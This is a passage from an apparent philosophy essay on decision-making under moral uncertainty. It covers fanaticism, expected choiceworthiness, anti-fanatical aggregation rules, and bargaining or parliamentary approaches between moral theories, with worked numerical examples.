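Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ignores the best and worst tails of the possible results except to break ties. This solves the problem of fine descriptions, but a sharp threshold remains. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the rule implies that saving one life with a probability just above that is better than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. A large enough prize with a probability just above the threshold can also outweigh any sure good. The rule therefore excludes some improbable prizes while accepting others that seem no better.

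Knowledge-first decision theory offers a less arbitrary reason to ignore a possibility, namely that the person knows it is false. People can know something while giving some credence to its negation. Pascal plausibly knows that the mugger can't do magic, so the theory permits him to keep his wallet.

Baker grants this but denies that people know enough about ethics to use the same reply. We don't know that absolutism is false. Longtermism holds that many present choices matter enormously because of their effects on countless future people, and we don't know that it is false either. Amplified theories are even harder to rule out. On a common view, a person knows something only if she would not easily have been wrong in a very similar case. If someone glances at a hall that contains exactly fifty people and judges that there are at least fifty, she doesn't know it, because she could easily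 have made the same judgment about forty-nine. Similarly, suppose she defines an amplified theory as fanatical if its stakes are at least k times those of the original, and she judges a theory fanatical when its stakes are exactly k times as large. She would have made the same judgment if the stakes had been very slightly smaller, and the theory would not then have met her definition. So she doesn't know on that ground that the theory is false.

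### Equal influence

If the director rescales the theories to give them equal variance, no theory will have enormous stakes. With only two options, the difference in value between the options becomes the same size on both theories, so she should follow the theory in which she has a credence of 0.999 and fund the clinic.

Baker argues that this rescaling removes MEC's best feature, its sensitivity to the size of the stakes. In his example, a person is evenly divided between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Neglecting the duties Singer describes could mean ignoring preventable deaths, while neglecting Dudeism would only mean missing some bowling. It seems that she should devote far more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling, but rescaling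 gives the two views equal influence. Since sensitivity to stakes was the main reason to prefer MEC to My Favorite Theory, rescaling leaves much less reason to use MEC.

### Benefits to each individual

Since the ways of avoiding fanaticism have such serious drawbacks, perhaps we should accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple argument for this that starts from what is good for each person. Suppose there are three people and three equally likely states of the world. One program is certain to give a benefit of 1 to one person, but the state determines who gets it. The other gives everyone a benefit of 1.1 in one of the states and nothing in the other two.

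| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One person helped for certain** | | | | |
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| **Everyone helped or nobody** | | | | |
| Person 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Person 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Person 3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

Each person has a one-in-three chance of benefiting under either program, but would get more from the all-or-nothing one. If that program is better for each person, it seems better overall. With a million people and a million states, the same reasoning implies that we should give up the certainty of helping one person for a one-in-a-million chance of helping everyone.

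The argument also assumes that choosing the beneficiary at random is as good as helping a particular person for certain, and that "better than" is transitive. Someone could reject the conclusion by saying that it matters whether anybody gets helped at all, even if no individual's prospects improve. But she would then have to choose a program that gives everyone affected worse prospects.

But the argument doesn't establish fanaticism in its full strength. A person could accept it and still have bounded values, for example by maximizing expected average welfare with limits on how well or badly any life can go. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the director's choice. If the ordinary theory is true, funding the research doesn't improve the prospects of anyone who matters, so the director still needs MEC to get from her credences to a decision.

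Baker also considers what would follow from accepting fanaticism about moral theories. The most important research project would be working out which high-stakes theories deserve the most credence. Researchers would move from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, looking for theories with ever larger infinities, and people would then have to live by whichever theory prevailed. Baker counts this as a reason to prefer non-fanatical rivals to MEC, though not as proof that MEC is false.

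### Prospects better than all their outcomes

The theoretical case against fanaticism starts from the St. Petersburg game. A ticket has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. Its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite, so the ticket is better than any finite prize. But every prize it can pay is finite, so the ticket is better than each of its possible outcomes.

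This leads to strange behavior. Suppose someone has a ticket and could exchange it for an independent one with the same odds. The two tickets are equally good, so she has no reason to swap. Then she learns that hers has won 1,024. She should now give up the 1,024 and pay a fee to get the other ticket. She can predict that she would do this whatever she won, so she will end up paying for a swap she could have made for free before she looked. If she can't swap in advance, it makes sense for her to pay to avoid finding out what she won.

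The problem also affects people who don't maximize expected value. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is fanatical about gains can construct a similar gamble. She starts with some prize, finds a second so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A ticket with a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third and so on is then better than each of its possible outcomes. To avoid this, she would have to give up transitivity or the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

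The director's credences in amplified theories can have this structure. If her credence halves each time the stakes double, she may judge an act to be better than it would be if any one of the theories she takes seriously were true. Learning which theory was true would then always lower her estimate of the act's value.

### Timidity or recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the difficulty is general. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that would give ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. He then makes the same offer for each new ticket, 50,000 times in all.

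| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks worthwhile, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept a timid theory, on which, at some point, no increase in the prize could justify a tiny extra risk of losing it. The second is to accept a reckless theory, on which an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure thing. This is the positive half of fanaticism. The third is to deny transitivity, so that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket isn't better than the first.

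Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with an example that starts from a modest prize. When the prize is already huge, timidity can seem harmless, since even a small risk of losing it is serious. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of turning on and saving 1,000 people. Engineers can modify it to save 10,000, but if it turns on there will be a 1% chance of a fault, and then it will save only 999. This seems clearly worthwhile. A second change would multiply the larger number by ten again and save one fewer person if there is a fault, with the chance of a fault still 1%. That seems worthwhile too. After a thousand such changes, the machine would save 10^1,003 people if it worked but nobody if there was a fault, and its chance of saving anyone would have fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid person who refuses to let the chance fall from 10% to 9.9%, however many more lives it would save, must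 reject at least one of these changes.

Someone might hope to reduce the problem by giving most of her credence to timid theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that this won't work if she handles moral uncertainty with expected utility theory. They assume that she prefers one option to another whenever it is at least as good on every theory she takes seriously and better on at least one. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

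u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where all the weights are positive. If the theories agree that more of some good is better, and on one of them its value has no limit, then the sum has no limit either. So any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. This result doesn't require anyone to justify the weights, so a skeptic about intertheoretic comparisons can't dismiss it on that ground.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to their paper, treats the paradox as a reason to stop using formal decision theory when values are huge. People managed without the theory for most of history, and on this view they can sometimes violate it without being irrational. This response to the devil is attractive, but anyone who adopts it must still judge when the stakes are too large for formal decision theory. The stakes in the director's case, with a credence of 0.001 and a value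 of 1,000,000, might or might not be too large.

### Rules that resist fanaticism

Another approach still compares values across theories but combines them by a rule other than averaging. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) compare several such rules in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, using the example of a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right room. The left room is closed, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are at home. The robot's designers have given it a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which favors the left room because the expected number of people saved is higher, and 0.01 in a theory on which it has a nearly absolute duty to help the person it can see.

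| Option | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Duty theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC the robot should go right, because of a theory with a credence of 1%. Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would determine the ranking of the options. They prove four results:

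- MEC is fanatical at every level, however small k is.
- So is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst score on any theory is highest, since it ignores credences entirely.
- A trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest scores for each option up to a total credence of k at each end, isn't fanatical at level k or below, but it is at every level above k.
- Choosing the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence, isn't fanatical at any level below one half.

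With a trim of 0.1, the robot ignores the duty theory and goes left. It also goes left under the median rule, because the median scores are −1 and −2.

These rules avoid fanaticism by ignoring stakes that may matter. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that under the median rule, a theory with a credence above one half always determines the choice. The rule therefore gives the same reckless answer as My Favorite Theory in the earlier case of animals with a 49% chance of moral standing. The trimmed average does better in that case, because a credence of 49% is too large to drop. But with a trim of 0.1, a person can ignore a 10% credence that an act is an atrocity, while at 11% the same theory has its full weight and can determine what she should do. Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise but don't say how much, so anyone using the rule has to decide how unlikely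 a moral catastrophe must be before she may disregard it.

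## Would bargaining between moral theories work better?

Some philosophers suggest that a person unsure which moral theory is right should treat the theories as parties to a negotiation instead of averaging their scores. Each theory has an imaginary representative who wants whatever the theory recommends. The representative's bargaining power depends on the person's credence in the theory. The person should then do what the representatives would agree on.

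### Splitting resources

The simplest way to give every theory some power is to divide the person's resources among them. Under this rule, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Proportionality, someone with a credence of x% in a theory should use x% of her resources as it recommends. Jane, who was torn between deworming and soup kitchens, would give 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, whereas under MEC she would give everything to deworming. Open Philanthropy, which made grants for the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, adopted a similar policy of giving some of its money to each of several "worldviews."

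The wish to split between moral theories may be just a habit. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. That looks irrational. Lloyd answers that his intuition about splitting between theories survives reflection much better, but this is only a report of his own intuitions.

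Proportionality also gives no answer when the options can't be divided. In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a person can save two strangers from a runaway trolley only by pushing George, a bystander with a heavy backpack, in front of it. She has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires this and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it, but she must either push him or not, so she can't split the decision in those proportions.

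Even when Jane can divide her resources, the shares may cancel out. Suppose she is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people, even happy ones. She can fund a fertility program that leads to two extra births or a contraception program that prevents two. If she gives half her money to each, the number of births stays the same, which is no better on either theory than giving nothing. Malaria nets would do some good on both theories, but neither ranks them first, so under Proportionality she gives nothing to them.

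### A market for moral theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep Proportionality as a starting point and let the representatives trade. For resources that can be divided, their Moral Marketplace Theory works as follows:

1. Each representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in the theory.
2. Without a deal, each spends that share as the theory recommends. The result is called the disagreement point, D.
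3. The representatives make a deal only if it benefits all of them compared with D.
4. If several deals would do so, they choose the plan A with the largest product of gains:

[c₁(A) − c₁(D)] × [c₂(A) − c₂(D)]

This last step is the Nash bargaining solution. It tends to favor equal gains: a plan that gives each side a gain of 4 scores 16, while one that gives them 2 and 6 scores 12. John Nash proved in 1950 that it is the only solution that meets four conditions. Rescaling one party's values makes no difference, and no other available plan is better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Finally, removing a plan that they weren't going to choose changes nothing, provided that D stays the same. (Equalizing variances and the Borda rule both fail this last condition.)

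In Jane's case, let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that her donations are worth 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism. At the disagreement point, f and c are both 0.5, so both values are 0. The product of the gains is then

(3m + 10(f − c)) × (3m − 10(f − c)) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

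This is largest when m is 1, so Jane should give everything to malaria nets.

The deal changes if Jane's credences are less even. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an informal precursor of the marketplace account, Plant (2022) suggests that a representative with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with one who has only £1, and let the other side cancel a little of the good. But they could still make a small deal in which each moves £1 to malaria nets. If Jane had a credence of 0.8 in total utilitarianism, she would give about 44% to nets and 56% to fertility under the formula. Under MEC, with the same numbers on a common scale, she would give everything to fertility, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, compared with 3 for nets.

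When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead hold a lottery among the representatives, in which each one's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in that representative's theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. In George's case they have nothing to trade, so there would be a 10% chance that the person pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive." Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version without randomness, in which the person chooses whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, so she leaves George alone.

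### Ten giraffes and twenty canaries

Their best example of a deal over an indivisible choice is a flooding mine, with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. If someone followed Proportionality literally and used half her bricks on each shaft, debris would wash into both and kill all the animals.

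She gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. A giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 6 + 12 = 18 | 6 + 12/4 = 9 | 13.5 |
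| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a deal, each representative has a 50% chance of deciding. Singer's would block shaft B and Kagan's would block shaft A, so the disagreement point is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Agreeing to block neither shaft gains them 3 and 1.5 respectively, and no other plan gives a larger product of gains.

MEC also favors blocking neither shaft, since that option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues print its values as 16 and 8, but the correct values, based on the number of animals saved, are 18 and 9. With the printed values, its expected choiceworthiness would be only 12, and MEC would favor blocking shaft B. The bargain would stay the same, so the error makes the two methods appear to disagree. The case is therefore a good argument against splitting the bricks, but it gives no reason to prefer bargaining to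 MEC.

### Parliaments, bargainers and owners

The idea of bargaining between moral theories is older than the marketplace version. Nick Bostrom described a moral parliament in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, based on work with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a majority has a reason to bargain with small groups. Someone who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism might then live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on existential risks.

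Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply this approach to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. The pie is best for her own welfare, and the theory she finds most likely, at 40%, counts only human welfare. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The curry is permissible only on theories with a total credence of 30%, but Newberry and Ord expect it to win because no delegate would strongly object to it. This is a sensible guess about how the debate would go, not a calculation. They acknowledge that majority votes can go in circles, as Ursula's swaps did.

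A formula removes the guesswork. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also multiply gains over a disagreement point, but they raise each gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory. Suppose someone gives a share λ of her budget to one cause and the rest to another, each theory values only its own cause, and the disagreement point is worth nothing on either. With a credence of p in the first theory, she should maximize

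λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p)

This is highest when p/λ = (1 − p)/(1 − λ), which means λ = p. The formula therefore supports proportional splitting in simple cases.

But it doesn't seem to capture why people want to split their donations. Tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole budget has the same expected value on each theory as splitting, so the formula ranks the two equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that people who want to split generally don't feel that a coin toss would be just as good, and partly for this reason they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC.

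They also leave the disagreement point open. It could be a lottery among the theories, the worst available result on each theory, or the result of doing nothing. Lloyd shows that this choice matters. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a risk-averse theory that favors global health. If failure to agree means a lottery, the theory's representative will settle for about half the money rather than risk getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should have less influence because it is risk-averse. In his property-rights approach, which the marketplace account later built on, each representative owns a share of the money from the start and can't lose it in a lottery.

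Lloyd also replaces Nash's product with a rule that uses only rankings, to include theories without an interval scale. Suppose the representatives rank three plans X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z. They choose Y because everyone ranks it first or second, while X and Z each come last in at least one ranking. The rule ignores how much better one plan is than another, even within a single theory. Its result also depends on how one counts the plans, as with some earlier rules.

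### A common scale and fanaticism

Kaczmarek and colleagues are right that bargaining doesn't require a common scale. If everything mattered nine times as much on Kagan's view, blocking neither shaft would still give the largest product of gains, because every product would be nine times as large. Under MEC, blocking shaft A would now win, by 50 to 49.5. So someone who can't defend an exchange rate between the two views can still use the Nash solution, though each view still needs its own interval scale. They also have to defend a disagreement point, and giving equally credible views equal ownership relies on an analogy with property, not on a fact about ethics.

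Bargaining also offers considerable protection against fanaticism. The foundation director with a credence of 0.001 in the theory that favors insect research would give the research 0.1% of a divisible budget, whether its value under that theory was a million or a billion.

The protection is incomplete in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version because a theory's bargaining power also depends on what happens if there is no deal. Suppose the director must fund one project, and having no deal would be worth −200,000 on the ordinary theory but no worse than the clinic on the high-stakes theory. On the ordinary theory, the clinic is worth 100 and the research 0, so that theory's representative loses little by accepting the research and a great deal by refusing. The formula then selects the research, despite the high-stakes theory's credence of 0.001. The marketplace version avoids this particular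 result because its disagreement point consists only of what the theories recommend.

Proponents also claim that bargaining makes morality less demanding. A person who is 10% confident in Singer's view that we must give most of our money to the poor, and otherwise accepts a common-sense view on which giving is optional, could donate 10% of her spare money and buy a car with the rest. But if the car and the donation are equally acceptable on the common-sense view, its representative loses nothing if she donates the rest too, and Singer's representative gains. Nash's condition requires that no available plan be better for one party and no worse for the others, so she should donate all her spare money. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this result by stipulating that an indifferent representative may choose either option.

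### What happens to the stakes?

Lloyd acknowledges that his approach gives the same advice when someone moves her credence from a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. He thinks this is correct because he doesn't believe that choiceworthiness can be compared across theories. He denies that the comparison is obvious even between two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count, since the version that counts only humans could be said to give humans more weight. If he is wrong about even a few such cases, his approach leaves out information that a morally uncertain person should use.

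The earlier case of animals with a 49% chance of moral standing shows how serious this problem can be. There are only two options, and the theories rank them in opposite orders, so their representatives have no deal to make. Under bargaining, the person should therefore massively harm the animals for a tiny human benefit or, if she uses the lottery, take a 51% chance of doing so. My Favorite Theory had the same reckless implication.

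Defenders can reply that representatives may trade across several choices. Plant describes a diner who is 60% confident that eating meat is permissible and 40% confident that it is seriously wrong. The representative for the first view, who doesn't much mind skipping meat, could agree to a salad in return for, say, more charity work later. Lloyd gives an example with two equally likely theories and two spending decisions, where each theory gives more weight to a different decision. Splitting the money evenly both times is worth 750 on each theory, while letting each representative control all the money in the decision that matters more to their theory is worth 1,100 on each.

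Trading lets bargaining account for how much a choice matters compared with other choices under the same theory, but not for whether one theory has more at stake overall than another. Someone evenly divided between Singer's view and Dudeism would start by giving each half her resources, so Baker's objection to equal variance also applies to bargaining.

### How theories and decisions are grouped

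My Favorite Theory gives different answers depending on how finely a person divides her theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula avoids this problem. If she splits a theory into identical copies, the copies' exponents add up to her original credence in that theory, so the product stays the same.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the product without exponents and say the difference is unimportant for their purposes. But leaving out the exponents makes the result depend on how Jane counts theories. Suppose she divides her credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism among ten versions that agree about all three charities. The utilitarian gain now appears ten times in the product, and the solution gives about 17% to the fertility program instead of giving everything to malaria nets. Adding the exponents would prevent this change.

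Bargaining's dependence on how decisions are grouped is harder to avoid. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one.

| Combined plan | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
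| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she considers both decisions together, the bargain is to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly the best plan on both theories. If she considers each decision separately, the theories disagree on both, and under the bargaining formula she tosses a fair coin each time. She could then end up killing someone and helping the homeless, which is much worse on both theories. Under MEC, the best plan is the same whether she makes the decisions together or separately.

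Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time, and Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once. This gives the right result in her case. But if she had heard about the $1 million only after making the first choice, killing one person could have been permissible, although neither theory had changed. Lloyd proposes working out what the representatives would have agreed over all her choices so far if she had always had her present evidence and credences. That removes some of the arbitrariness, but hardly anyone could do the calculation. Newberry and Ord see a similar dilemma for the moral parliament, where deciding one issue at a time can lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory, but settling a whole life's choices at once is too complicated to be useful.

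### Does it still need precise credences?

Credences determine how much each representative owns, so a person who can't defend a precise credence can't say exactly how to divide her money. But a small error often matters less than it does under MEC. Under MEC, the earlier donor, whose credence in theory 1 is between 0.2 and 0.5, should give everything to B if it is below 1/3 and everything to A if it is above. Under Proportionality, she would give A between 20% and 50% of the money, and an error of 0.05 in her credence would misdirect 5% of it. The representatives can't improve on this split by bargaining, because putting money into C would always make at least one of them worse off.

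In the mine case, the exact credence matters even less, because bargaining leads to blocking neither shaft for any credence in Singer's view from 0.32 to 0.68. But when no compromise exists, bargaining without a lottery also has a sharp threshold, so it would not settle whether to push George if the credence in the theory that requires pushing him ranged from 0.4 to 0.6.
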